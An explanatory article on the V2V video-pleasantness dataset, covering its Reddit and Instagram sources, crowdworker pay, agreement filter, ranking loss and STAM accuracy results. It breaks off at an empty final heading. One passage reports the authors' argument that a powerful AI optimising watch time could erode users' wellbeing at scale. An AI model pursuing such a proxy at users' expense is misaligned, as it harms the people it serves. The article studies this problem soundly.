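# Video to Valence (V2V): a dataset for predicting how pleasant videos are to watch

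## What the dataset contains and why it was built

Video to Valence (V2V) is a dataset of 26,670 short, silent videos, with human judgements about which of them are more pleasant to watch. Researchers train a computer model on some of the judgements and test how well it predicts the rest. The aim is to find out whether a model can tell from the pictures alone how good or bad a video will make a person feel. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduced V2V along with Video Cognitive Empathy (VCE), a larger dataset that includes every V2V video and labels its videos with the emotions that viewers reported.

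The V2V videos average 14.3 seconds and total 106 hours. Paid annotators ordered videos by how pleasant they are to watch, and the dataset contains only these orderings, with no ratings of individual videos. A typical entry is a pair of video numbers, such as 52694 and 15036, with the more pleasant video second. The training set has 11,038 pairs covering 16,125 videos. The test set has 3,189 pairs covering 6,223 videos, and 1,758 lists of three or four videos, ordered from least to most pleasant, covering another 4,322. The three groups share no videos, so models are tested only on videos that were not in the training set.

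Mazeika and colleagues released the paper in October 2022 and published it in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The title page gives only university addresses for the nine authors, with six at the University of California, Berkeley, two (Mantas Mazeika and David Forsyth) at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and one (Steven Basart) at the University of Chicago. The paper is also linked to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that the paper's last author, Dan Hendrycks, co-founded in 2022. The World Economic Forum's *Dan Hendrycks* profile lists him as the center's executive director and two of the other authors, Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song, as his doctoral advisers at Berkeley. CAIS lists the paper under "Machine Ethics" on its *AI Safety Research* page, but that page includes papers from as early as 2016,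 six years before the center existed, so the listing does not establish that CAIS funded or housed the work.

### Valence, pleasantness, wellbeing and utility

Valence is how positive or negative a feeling is. Relief at finding a lost wallet has positive valence, and disappointment at a cancelled holiday has negative valence. Valence differs from arousal, which is how stirred up a person is. *A Protocol for Cross-Validating Large Crowdsourced Data*, a paper on an earlier video dataset, puts "calm" and "bored" together at the inactive end of arousal, though most people would much rather be calm than bored.

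In V2V, pleasantness is how positive or negative it feels overall to watch a particular video. Most people find a clip of a kitten falling asleep pleasant and a clip of someone shutting a finger in a car door unpleasant, even if the second clip opens with ten seconds of a sunny street.

Wellbeing is how well a person's life or experience goes for them. Someone who spends a dull evening on a tax return gets no pleasure from it but may still be better off for doing it. Theories of wellbeing disagree about such cases. Mazeika and colleagues lean towards hedonism, the theory that wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, and treat pleasantness as a measure of wellbeing.

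A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A person might assign 10 to dinner with friends, 6 to a night at home and 1 to a night at the airport. In V2V, the outcomes are videos, and a trained model assigns the numbers.

### Why the authors wanted gradations

Mazeika and colleagues call the simplest labels for a video, "positive" and "negative", a "vast oversimplification" because valence varies continuously, even within a single emotion. For example, two frightening videos may both be unpleasant, but nearly everyone would rather watch one than the other. Labeling both "negative" would lose that difference.

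A two-way label would lose a lot of information, especially in this collection, because positive emotions are more common than negative ones in VCE. Much of the material would get the same label, and the label would not rank those videos. It would also be of little use for choosing between videos, since it couldn't help a system pick one of twenty cheerful clips that are all labeled positive.

However, V2V's comparisons don't show whether a video is pleasant in absolute terms. If annotators prefer video B to video A, B may be delightful or merely less horrible than A. A positive/negative label would distinguish these cases. The VCE labels for the same videos partly make up for its absence, since a clip that viewers associate with horror and disgust is unlikely to be pleasant.

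### The problem with engagement

The practical motive comes from recommender systems, the programs that choose what a person sees next on a video site or social network. Their designers would like to know what users value and how each video affects them, but they commonly use watch time and engagement (clicks, likes, shares) instead because these are easier to measure. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a system can then maximise engagement while its users are unhappy. For instance, content that provokes envy or anger can hold attention very well and still be bad for people who see it constantly. The researchers suggest that a model that predicts feelings from the video itself could give recommenders a better target.

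In an appendix on risks from advanced AI, the researchers also argue that a powerful future system built to maximise watch time or a similar proxy might erode wellbeing on a much larger scale. They offer the two datasets as a step towards better objectives.

There is now fairly direct evidence on how far engagement diverges from users' own judgements. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts selected by Twitter's ranking algorithm with those in a reverse-chronological feed. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm selected. The result fits the V2V paper's argument well, but it concerns a feed of mostly written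 posts at one company, and feeling worse about political opponents is narrower than feeling worse in general.

*Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of social media sessions that people regretted, is a closer match for watch time. Average regret was highest for YouTube (3.80) and TikTok (3.61), and lowest for LinkedIn (1.70). Session length correlated only weakly with regret (0.20), accounting for about 4% of the variation. The gap between the time people meant to spend and the time they spent had a stronger correlation (0.48). Long sessions were therefore not reliably bad, but the study gives no sign that longer sessions are better, which designers who maximise watch time have to assume.

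V2V's annotators judged how pleasant a video is to watch, but regret comes afterwards. Someone could enjoy a whole evening of kitten clips and regret it later that night. Replacing watch time with predicted pleasantness would deal with the envy and anger in the paper's example, but it might not prevent this kind of regret.

Mazeika and colleagues first want to measure whether video models can predict emotional responses at all, and they do not offer V2V for use in a working recommender. They restrict both datasets to academic research, discourage their use in deployed systems and oppose using them for addictive recommendation or persuasion. They also acknowledge that a model that predicts emotional responses could make persuasive media more effective.

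### Video Cognitive Empathy

V2V's videos come from the Video Cognitive Empathy (VCE) dataset, and the authors used VCE's labels to help choose which videos to compare. Cognitive empathy is the ability to understand how someone else feels or would feel in a given situation. VCE contains 61,046 videos, 50,000 for training and 11,046 for testing. They average 14.1 seconds and total 239 hours.

All the videos are silent. The authors removed the sound because films often produce emotion through music and lighting, and they wanted to know how feelings depend on the events a video shows. Annotators could tick a box to mark a video that relies on audio. Removing the sound makes the task cleaner but less like ordinary viewing. In *LIRIS-ACCEDE*, a 2015 paper on an earlier dataset, Baveye, Dellandréa and colleagues had already objected to another collection of silent clips, arguing that removing the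 sound clearly changes how viewers perceive them.

The labels use 27 emotions, including admiration, adoration, sexual desire and surprise. The list comes from the psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, who in 2017 collected self-reports on 2,185 online videos and found that the reports separated into 27 distinct kinds. For VCE, between 12 and 15 annotators watched each video, with an average of 13. Each annotator chose one or more emotions that the video made them feel and rated the strength of each on a slider from 1 to 10. The slider started at 10, so an annotator who left it alone recorded the maximum. Because most internet videos are somewhat amusing, anyone who chose amusement had to choose a second emotion too.

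The dataset keeps the full distribution of responses rather than a single dominant emotion, and it includes videos on which annotators disagreed. "Video to Valence" argues that fear is still the dominant response to a frightening film even though the film does not frighten everyone, and that the pattern across a group changes with the video even when individuals are hard to predict. The annotators were mainly from the United States, so the pattern describes that group.

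*Emodiversity*, the project's public code repository (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022), includes the label for video 00000 as an example. The stored figures are averages on a scale from 0 to 1. Every figure in this label is a multiple of 1/120, which is what twelve annotators with ten-point sliders would produce if unchosen emotions counted as zero. The last column below converts the averages back into slider points on that assumption.

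| Emotion | Average intensity (0 to 1) | Slider points out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Admiration | 0.442 | 53 |
| Adoration | 0.233 | 28 |
| Awe | 0.225 | 27 |
| Surprise | 0.208 | 25 |
| Satisfaction | 0.142 | 17 |
| Excitement | 0.133 | 16 |
| Interest | 0.125 | 15 |
| Joy | 0.083 | 10 |
| Amusement | 0.067 | 8 |
| Anxiety | 0.067 | 8 |
| The other 17 emotions | 0 | 0 |

Admiration clearly has the highest score, but it received less than half of the possible points. Joy's ten points could have come from a single annotator who chose it and didn't move the slider. Small numbers in a VCE label may therefore reflect one person's reaction, so the top two or three emotions are more informative.

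The authors also use the labels to measure what they call emodiversity, the variety of emotions that a video evokes. They first rescale the 27 intensities so that they add up to 1, and then compute

exp(−Σ yᵢ log yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the share of emotion i. The result is 1 if all the intensity falls on one emotion and 27 if it falls equally on all of them. Video 00000 scores about 8.4, so it is roughly as varied as a video that evokes eight emotions in equal measure. Mazeika and colleagues cite psychological research that links emodiversity with better mental health, but that research concerns the variety of emotions in one person's life. A VCE label pools a dozen people. Eight viewers with one emotion each can give a video the same score as eight viewers who each feel all eight, and only the second video offers much variety to anyone.

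### Comparison with other datasets

Several groups had collected viewers' responses to video before 2022, but most of the collections were small. FilmStim, for example, has 70 film excerpts for inducing states such as anger or tenderness in psychology experiments, and DEAP has 120 one-minute excerpts from music videos. The table follows the comparison in Mazeika and colleagues' paper, with fuller counts for two entries.

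| Dataset | Type of label | Number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| COGNIMUSE | affective labels | 7 |
| HUMAINE | affective labels | 50 |
| FilmStim | affective labels | 70 |
| DEAP | affective labels, video of viewers' faces | 120 |
| VideoEmotion | discrete emotions | 1,101 |
| LIRIS-ACCEDE | rankings by valence and by arousal | 160 films, cut into 9,800 clips |
| EEV | facial expressions of viewers | 5,153 listed; 23,574 in full |
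| VCE | intensities of 27 emotions | 61,046 |
| V2V | relative pleasantness | 26,670 |

The two corrections matter for judging how new V2V was. Mazeika and colleagues list 5,153 videos for EEV, but *EEV Dataset* (Sun, Liu and Cowen, 2020) reports 23,574, totaling 1,700 hours. Only a subset of EEV is public, which may explain the lower figure. EEV also differs in its labels, which a computer program read from the faces of people reacting to the videos, while V2V and VCE rely on what people reported.

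LIRIS-ACCEDE is the dataset most similar to V2V. Mazeika and colleagues list it as having 160 videos, but that is the number of films. Annotators compared 9,800 clips of 8 to 12 seconds, so V2V has just under three times as many videos. The annotation method was also similar to V2V's. Baveye and colleagues showed people two clips and asked which conveyed the more positive emotion. They collected more than 582,000 answers on about 187,000 pairs from 1,517 annotators in 89 countries, then ranked all the clips by valence.

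That is about 38 comparisons per clip, while the average video in V2V's training portion appears in 1.4. Each clip's rank in LIRIS-ACCEDE therefore comes directly from human answers. Most V2V videos were compared with only one other video, so placing them all on one scale requires a trained model. But V2V has more videos, and they are everyday material from Reddit and Instagram rather than scenes from films.

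Newer datasets have mostly gone back to naming emotions. *eMotions* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected 27,996 short videos with sound from Douyin, Kuaishou and TikTok, slightly more than V2V. Human annotators gave each video one of six labels, such as excitation or sadness. *Benchmarking Dynamic Affective Reasoning* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) divided 15,087 of VCE's videos into 36,908 segments, each labelled with one of the 27 emotions and a written explanation of why a viewer would feel it. AI models wrote these labels and other AI models checked them, so they are weaker evidence about real viewers than VCE's reports. The segments average 5.8 seconds, compared with 14.3 for a whole video. If feelings do shift that quickly, V2V annotators, who had to give one judgment on a whole clip, were often weighing two or three different feelings against each other.

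## How the videos were chosen and ranked

### The sources

Mazeika and colleagues hand-picked 45 Reddit forums and 38 Instagram hashtags that they thought were likely to evoke emotion, and students on the team downloaded videos from them. Some are named for a feeling (HorriblyDepressing, oddlysatisfying, happyvideo) and others for a kind of event (IdiotsInCars, CatastrophicFailure, proposalvideo). A few feature reversals, such as the forum nonononoyes, where disaster looks certain but doesn't happen, and yesyesyesyesno, which has the opposite.

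The forum a video came from is a fair guide to how people reacted to it. Amusement was the most common emotion for videos from "funny", and admiration for those from "fastworkers", where people post clips of manual work done at great speed. Annotators' responses to the same clip still varied a lot. The collection leans towards striking material because people seldom post clips of ordinary events, but boredom was still the seventh most common of the 27 emotions in VCE.

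The authors removed the sound and screened out inappropriate videos, first with an automated nudity detector and then by manually checking each video's thumbnail. A thumbnail is a single still image, so this check could easily miss something that appears halfway through. The nudity detector would also have let through injuries and accidents, which the authors had sought out. Their list includes HadToHurt, a forum for painful mishaps.

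### The annotators

The labels for both datasets come from 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small online tasks. Most were in the United States. Workers first had to pass a qualification test. One VCE question asked which emotion a person may feel on seeing someone stub a toe: awe, excitement, calmness or empathetic pain. A question like this screens out people who click at random or can't follow the English, but it doesn't identify especially good judges of feeling. For V2V, the authors also tracked how often workers agreed with each other and dropped those who seemed to be choosing at random.

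Workers earned 35 cents for each V2V task of 15 video pairs. Thirty videos of average length last about seven minutes, so a worker who watched them one after another earned less than $3 an hour, and one who played both videos of a pair at the same time earned less than $6. The US federal minimum wage was $7.25. Pay this low gives people a reason to hurry, but the instructions included a warning that anyone who chose randomly would be banned and have all their tasks rejected.

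### How the authors chose the pairs

VCE's 61,046 videos can form about 1.9 billion pairs, and comparing most of them would waste workers' time. Mazeika and colleagues point out that nearly everyone prefers joy to fear, so comparing a joyful video with a frightening one adds very little information. Researchers who work with written scenarios can avoid this problem by changing one detail, such as "my train left on time" to "my train left without me". Doing the same with video was impractical, so Mazeika and colleagues used the VCE labels to find informative pairs.

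They measured the distance between two videos by taking the difference in score for each of the 27 emotions and adding up the differences, ignoring minus signs:

d(a, b) = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Suppose one video scores 0.5 for joy and 0.1 for surprise, and another scores 0.4 for empathic pain and 0.1 for surprise, with zeros elsewhere. The distance between them is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.9. The authors calculated this distance from the annotators' labels and again from the predictions of two video models, TimeSformer and STAM. They looked mainly for pairs whose labels were far apart but whose predictions were relatively close, and these make up a large portion of V2V. The rest include random pairs, pairs with similar labels and pairs with similar predictions.

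The main strategy is to find pairs of videos that look similar to a model but that people react to differently. For example, one video might show a child sledging down a hill and stopping at the bottom, while the other shows a child hitting a fence on the way down. A model that has mostly learned to recognise sledging would predict similar emotions for both.

This makes V2V harder for models than a random sample of pairs, so a model's accuracy on V2V probably understates how well it would order two clips picked at random. The effect should be strongest for STAM, which the authors later used in their V2V experiments, because its mistakes helped to select the pairs.

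For people, the same strategy usually makes the choice easier, since a large distance means the two videos produced different feelings. But the formula doesn't distinguish pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. A video that evokes awe can be as far from an amusing one as a disgusting video is, and workers might split evenly between awe and amusement. Some of the differences between labels will also be due to chance, because only about 13 people labelled each video. The authors dealt with both problems by collecting new votes on every pair.

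### The question

The instructions, given in the supplement to Mazeika and colleagues' paper, asked workers "which video do you think other MTurkers would think is the most pleasant". Workers were to go by their own preference only if they were uncertain. If both videos were unpleasant, they were to choose the less unpleasant one. They were to judge each video as a whole and disregard how they felt in the middle, which matters a good deal for a clip from nonononoyes. They were also to disregard how weird, entrancing or surprising a video was.

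Workers who were still unsure could imagine standing in the scene next to the person with the camera. This advice did not apply to cartoons or heavily edited videos. For staged scenes, workers were to judge how pleasant the video was to observe.

A worker could therefore be predicting other people's opinions, reporting a personal reaction or imagining being there, and the label does not record which. These judgements can differ. A skier's footage of a run down a cliff may be pleasant to watch but terrifying to imagine being part of. Someone who is afraid of dogs may dislike a clip of puppies and still know that most people will choose it.

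VCE's instructions asked how each video "makes you feel", so its annotations are self-reports. V2V's main question asks for a guess about other people, so an answer is a self-report only when a worker fell back on a personal reaction. In a caption, however, the authors describe both datasets as annotated with "subjective self-reports". The guesses in V2V may well be good. The authors remark that most people are quite good at predicting how others will feel, though they did not test this by asking a separate group of workers only about their own reactions to the same pairs.

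Hacker and von Ahn (2009) asked a similar question in an online game. Each player saw two images and clicked on the one they thought their partner would prefer, and both scored points if they chose the same image. The researchers combined millions of judgements from tens of thousands of players into a single ranking of all the images.

Asking workers about others' preferences tends to raise agreement because they are all estimating the same thing. Suppose 70% of workers would rather watch a kitten than a snake, and all of them know this is the usual preference. If asked about their own taste, 70% would answer "kitten", but if asked about other workers, all of them could give that answer. Near-unanimous votes in V2V can therefore hide a sizeable minority who would feel differently.

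Workers rated each pair on a four-grade scale, from strongly preferring one video to strongly preferring the other, and could skip one pair per task. The files that Mazeika and colleagues released keep only the order of preference. The grades would have helped to show whether the difference in pleasantness between videos of a sleeping kitten and a finger in a car door is larger than the difference between two kitten videos.

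The V2V paper notes that people are more consistent when they rank pairs than when they give ratings on a scale. *From Crowdsourced Rankings to Affective Ratings*, a paper on labelling emotion in media, also argues for comparisons, on the grounds that comparing two items takes less mental effort and annotators agree more when they describe emotions in relative terms.

### The agreement filter

The authors first collected six votes on each pair and stopped there if workers disagreed a lot. They collected three more votes on each remaining pair and kept it only if at least eight of the nine workers chose the same video. Stopping early saved money and lost few pairs that would have qualified, since a pair with two dissenters among the first six votes could no longer reach eight out of nine.

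A short calculation gives the effect of this rule. Let p be the share of all workers who would choose video B over video A. If workers vote independently, the chance that the pair survives is

p⁹ + 9p⁸(1 − p) + (1 − p)⁹ + 9(1 − p)⁸p.

The first two terms are the chances that exactly nine and exactly eight workers choose B, and the last two are the corresponding chances for A.

| Workers who would choose the more popular video | Chance that the pair survives |
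|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 70% | 20% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 95% | 93% |

If V2V had started with 100 pairs on which people were evenly split, 100 on which 80% preferred the same video, and 100 on which 95% did, about 140 pairs would have passed the filter. Only four of those would be evenly split pairs, and their order in the dataset would be due to chance. The filter would also remove more than half of the pairs with an 80% preference, so most contested preferences are left out of the dataset.

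Mazeika and colleagues do not report how many pairs they discarded, but research on music suggests that disagreement about valence is common. For *A Comparative Study of Western and Chinese Classical Music* (2020), three annotators judged which of two excerpts had the higher valence, and the researchers used the majority judgment. Annotators agreed on 76.1% of the comparisons. The researchers could not discard the contested comparisons because they needed a result for every comparison to rank all the excerpts.

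At least eight of the nine votes on any pair in V2V match the label, so when a model disagrees with the label, the model is usually wrong. But requiring this much agreement removes real differences in taste along with careless clicks. *ReactionBench* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models understand people's reactions to videos, notes that disagreement between annotators can reflect perspective rather than noise. VCE, which has the same team as V2V, took a similar view, but V2V kept only what it calls "clear-cut comparisons". A roller coaster filmed from the front seat would delight some workers and sicken others, and most pairs that divided workers in this way would have been dropped from both the training set and the test set. High accuracy on V2V is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle such a video.

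The agreement also comes from a particular group, mostly American online workers who were asked to predict the taste of other online workers. LIRIS-ACCEDE's annotators were much more international. Mazeika and colleagues warn that the workers and the people in the videos may not represent a wide range of cultures, and that responses to some material, such as political videos, can differ considerably between populations. V2V's files don't record who voted, so nobody can use them to check whether younger and older workers, or Americans and Indians, preferred different videos. Such differences are likely, given that Hacker and von Ahn could predict a player's gender from preferences on a specially chosen set of images.

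### Why there is no overall ranking

V2V's 11,038 training pairs provide too few comparisons to link all 16,125 training videos. Before any comparisons, each video is its own group, and each comparison can reduce the number of groups by at most one, by joining two of them. The 11,038 comparisons therefore leave at least 16,125 − 11,038 = 5,087 separate groups, averaging at most about three videos each.

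No chain of comparisons connects videos in different groups, so the votes can't be used to tell whether a video in one group is more pleasant than a video in another. Even within a group, the order may be incomplete. If workers preferred B to both A and C, those votes don't determine whether A or C is more pleasant.

Ranking every video in V2V would have been expensive. The researchers in the music study ranked their excerpts with quicksort, a standard sorting method. They compared every excerpt with a single reference excerpt, which split the collection into a higher and a lower part, then chose a new reference within each part and repeated the process until every excerpt had a rank. Sorting V2V's 16,125 videos this way would take about 270,000 comparisons on average, each with up to nine votes. That is 24 times as many comparisons as the training set contains.

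Absolute ratings can also link separate groups. In *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a dataset on the picture quality of compressed videos, workers compared only versions of the same original, so the scores could not be compared across originals. The researchers also collected a standard quality rating for every video, which put all the videos on one scale. V2V has no such ratings, so a model has to learn from thousands of small groups what pleasant videos tend to look like and then score each video from its pictures.

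The test pairs overlap even less. The 3,189 pairs contain 6,223 different videos out of a possible 6,378. Almost every test video appears only once, so each pair is nearly a separate test of the model.

Video to Valence built its 1,758 test lists, each three or four videos long, by chaining pairs that overlap. If workers preferred B to A and C to B, the list runs A, B, C. Workers never ordered a whole list themselves, so this method assumes that they would also prefer C to A, which is likely when both votes were nearly unanimous but is not guaranteed. Some videos also appear in more than one list, since the lists have at least 5,274 places but cover only 4,322 videos. This overlap means that the lists amount to fewer than 1,758 independent tests. For example, two of the sample lists in the project's repository end with the same two videos, 53157 and 50334, and a model that puts those two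 in the wrong order fails both lists.

### Licence, permitted use and availability

The code has an MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it for almost any purpose. The annotations have a CC BY-SA 4.0 licence, which allows reuse, even commercially, by people who credit the authors and share adapted versions on the same terms. The videos have no licence because some may belong to other people.

Mazeika and colleagues rely on fair use for the videos, the part of US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. They quote three of the law's four factors: the purpose of the copying, how much of the work is copied and the effect on the work's market. The fourth is the nature of the copyrighted work. A non-commercial research purpose helps their case, while copying whole clips would weaken it. Courts decide fair use case by case, so anyone who downloads the videos is relying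 on a legal argument rather than the owners' permission. Researchers outside the United States may not have the same defence.

The V2V paper restricts use to academic research, though the licence on the annotations allows more. It advises against deployment partly because the sample is limited. Culture and personality strongly influence what people enjoy, and the datasets were not designed to let a model take either into account, so a product built on V2V would apply one group's shared taste to every user.

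The project's repository links to a Google Drive folder with both datasets, and the authors last updated the code in October 2022. Researchers were still using the videos in 2026. Zhang and colleagues took the raw clips for their dataset of emotional segments from VCE, and Zhao and colleagues listed VCE as openly available in November. Neither project needed the V2V comparison files, so their work is only indirect evidence that those files remain available. The datasets contain the video files themselves, not links to the original posts, so a clip stays in the collection even if the person who posted it takes it down.

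## How a model learns a pleasantness score and how accurate it is

### From comparisons to scores

V2V's votes leave the training videos in thousands of unconnected groups, so a model has to score each video separately. It takes frames from a video x and outputs a single number, f(x), as the pleasantness score. Because the same network scores every video, what it learns from one pair carries over to the others. If it learns from one pair to score laughing toddlers above crying ones, it will tend to do the same in every other group. Giving each video a single score also prevents circular preferences, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, which a model that judged videos two at a time could produce.

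During training, Mazeika and colleagues convert the two scores in a pair into a probability. If video j is the more pleasant one according to the workers and video i the less pleasant one, the model's probability for the correct order is

p = σ(f(xⱼ) − f(xᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, a large positive gap gives nearly 100% and a large negative gap gives nearly 0%. The training penalty, or loss, is binary cross-entropy. For a pair with a known order, this is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct order. The loss is close to zero when p is close to 1, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero.

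Suppose a model scores the kitten video 1.2 and the car-door video 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the correct order has a probability of 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss would be 1.17.

| Score gap (more pleasant minus less pleasant) | Probability of the correct order | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
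| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

After each batch of eight pairs, the training program adjusts the network to lower the loss, which tends to raise the kitten's score and lower the car door's. The correction to the two scores is proportional to 1 − p, so a pair in the wrong order with a gap of 0.8 gets more than twice the correction of a pair in the right order with the same gap. The researchers went through the training set ten times. Earlier work had used the same loss to train utility functions on written scenarios.

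### What the scores mean

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change the result, because scores of 1.2 and 0.4 would become 101.2 and 100.4, which are still 0.8 apart. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning, and a negative score does not mean that a video is unpleasant.

A wider gap between two videos' scores also doesn't necessarily mean a stronger preference. V2V's training labels treat every pair as a certain win, whether the vote was 9–0 or 8–1 and whether the workers' preference was strong or slight. Raising the winner's score further above the loser's therefore always lowers the loss, so there is no best gap. How wide the gaps become depends on how long training lasts, how large each adjustment is and how easily the network can tell the videos apart.

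Labels that recorded the share of workers who preferred each video would have fixed this. If 70% preferred the kitten, the loss would be lowest when the model also predicted 70%, which happens at a gap of 0.85. But V2V's agreement filter removed most pairs that divided workers this much, and the released labels give only the winner.

A gap between two videos' scores is therefore better evidence of the model's confidence in their order than of how much more pleasant one is. Suppose nearly everyone slightly prefers sleeping kittens to sleeping puppies. The model could learn as wide a gap between those two clips as between the kittens and a finger in a car door, because people would choose the kittens just as reliably in both comparisons.

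### How the authors measured accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs that a model puts in the right order. Random guessing would get 50%.

Listwise accuracy is the share of test lists, each with three or four videos, that a model orders entirely correctly. Three videos can go in six orders, so a random guess is right about 17% of the time, which is the chance level that Mazeika and colleagues give. Four videos can go in 24 orders, so chance for the longer lists is about 4%.

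### Results from 2022

The authors tested one type of video model on V2V. The model, STAM, combines information from a small number of evenly spaced frames in a video. One version used 8 frames and the other used 16, or about one frame every 0.9 seconds for a V2V video of average length. They trained each version with and without pretraining on Kinetics-400, a large collection of clips labelled with human actions. They also tried training on VCE's emotion labels as a second task.

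| Training | Pairwise, 8 frames | Pairwise, 16 frames | Listwise, 8 frames | Listwise, 16 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2V only | 62.8% | 63.4% | 26.9% | 26.7% |
| V2V and VCE | 63.2% | 63.4% | 25.7% | 26.8% |
| V2V, after Kinetics-400 | 84.4% | 86.7% | 38.8% | 44.6% |
| V2V and VCE, after Kinetics-400 | 84.9% | 86.4% | 38.4% | 43.2% |

Pretraining made by far the biggest difference. With 16 frames, it cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 36.6% to 13.3%. V2V's 11,038 training pairs are probably too few to teach a network both what is happening in a video and whether people will like it. A pretrained network can already recognize actions such as dancing and falling over, so it has much less to learn from V2V.

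Once the model had this pretraining, using more frames also helped, especially on lists. Adding VCE made no consistent difference. After pretraining, it changed results by at most 1.4 points, which could be due to chance in test sets of this size.

Mazeika and colleagues describe performance on both measures as far below the best achievable. This is clearly true for lists but harder to judge for pairs, because they did not measure how often a new worker would agree with the labels. Under the agreement filter, the original workers agreed with the labels at least 89% of the time. New workers would probably agree a little less often, since the filter kept only pairs on which the original workers happened to agree. STAM's 86.7% may therefore be fairly close to what one person could achieve.

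Comparing STAM with a newer model would not be quite fair, because the pairs were selected partly based on STAM's mistakes. A model with different weaknesses could score higher partly for that reason.

### Why whole lists are so much harder

A model gets a list right only if it orders every neighbouring pair correctly, so listwise accuracy was bound to be lower than pairwise accuracy. This explains only part of the fall from 86.7% to 44.6%.

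STAM must have been much less accurate on neighbouring videos within lists than on the separate test pairs, where it got 13.3% wrong. A list of three has two neighbouring pairs, so at that error rate at most 26.6% of lists would be wrong, even if no list had more than one mistake. At least 73.4% of lists of three would then be right, and at least 60.1% of lists of four. STAM's actual result is well below both figures. If every list had three videos, its accuracy on neighbouring pairs within them was at most 72%.

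The likely reason is that the middle video in a list is hard to place. A model can order many separate pairs correctly just by telling nice videos from nasty ones, as with the kitten and the car door. A list might also include a man dropping his ice cream, and a model that mainly separates nice from nasty can't reliably rank that video between the other two. Mazeika and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the listwise result better indicates how useful the scores would be in a recommender, which often has to choose among videos that are all fairly pleasant.

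### Predicting pleasantness from emotion labels

The authors also tested how well VCE's emotion labels predict the V2V orderings. They used logistic regression to give each emotion a weight, then added up the weighted emotions for each video and predicted that the video with the higher total was more pleasant. Accuracy was 89.6% with all 27 emotions, but 51% with joy alone, barely better than guessing.

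Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the first result that the presence of positive emotions is not enough to predict finer differences in valence, but joy is a poor stand-in for positive emotion. People who watch a sleeping kitten may report adoration or calmness but no joy. If the other video in the pair has no joy either, the regression has no basis for predicting which is more pleasant. The label for video 00000, for example, has joy well below admiration. *Modeling Induced Pleasure through Cognitive Appraisal Prediction via Multimodal Fusion* (Dab, Zall and Kangavari, 2026) also criticises broad labels such as "joy" for hiding different degrees of pleasure.

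A fairer test would use all the emotions to label each video positive or negative, then check what share of pairs those labels put in the right order. The 27-emotion regression suggests this share would be well above 51%, because it similarly gives high weights to pleasant emotions and low weights to unpleasant ones.

The 89.6% also needs some discounting, because V2V includes many pairs chosen for their very different emotion labels, which makes the labels unusually good at telling the two videos apart. Workers cast new votes on pleasantness, so the result is not circular, but the labels would probably do less well on random pairs.

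Pair selection probably raised the regression's score and lowered STAM's, so the three-point difference between them is not a fair comparison. The regression also had the advantage of using feelings reported by about 13 viewers of each test video, while STAM had only the frames.

Pair selection may also explain why VCE training did not help STAM even though VCE's labels predict pleasantness well. Many of the pairs are in V2V because models trained on VCE predicted similar emotions for both videos. Training STAM to make the same predictions would do little to help it distinguish the videos in those pairs.

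### Later results on VCE

Nobody appears to have published a new V2V score since 2022. In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues listed datasets on viewers' responses in a table. It includes VCE and two later projects that use VCE's videos, but not V2V. The 86.7% score therefore shows what one model could do in 2022, and evidence about newer models has to come from other tests.

VCE is the closest of these. Its main measure is top-3 accuracy, which counts a model's first choice of emotion as correct if it is among the three strongest in the human label. Random guessing gets 11.1%, and always answering "amusement" gets 35.7%. In 2022, STAM reached 66.4% and the best model, VideoMAE, reached 68.9%. Each doubling of the number of training videos raised accuracy by roughly the same amount.

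Guo, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *StimuVAR*, raised accuracy to 73.5% with a language model that can process video. They note that evenly spaced frames can miss a brief but important moment, such as the two seconds in a 20-second dashcam clip when a rock falls onto the road. Their system takes more frames from moments of sudden movement, which raised accuracy from 68.4% to 70.9%. Further training on written explanations of viewers' feelings raised it to 72.5%, and a component that selects the most relevant parts of the picture added the last percentage point. A 2023 model called MM-VEMA had already reached 73.3%, so StimuVAR's main advance was its ability to explain its answers.

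General video-language models that weren't trained on VCE did much worse. Guo and colleagues tested eight from 2023 and 2024, which scored between 20.9% and 38.6%. Only one of the eight did better than always answering "amusement". EmoVIT, a model trained on emotions in still images, scored 10.5%, slightly below random guessing. These models could often describe what was happening in a video but were poor at predicting the viewer's response. For a video of a skateboarder colliding with a cyclist, two of them predicted excitement, while the human label was empathic pain.

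Two newer tests use VCE's list of 27 emotions, but their scores are not comparable with top-3 accuracy. Zhang and colleagues divided VCE videos into emotional segments and required a model to name a segment's exact emotion and find roughly where it starts and ends. General models reached at most 17.9%, and a model trained on their dataset reached 28.6%. *PI-MLLM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached 43.2% on five-second clips of actions such as slicing and pouring, the kind of material found in V2V's "oddlysatisfying" forum. AI models wrote the labels in both datasets, so the scores partly measure agreement between models.

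### Comparing models with human viewers

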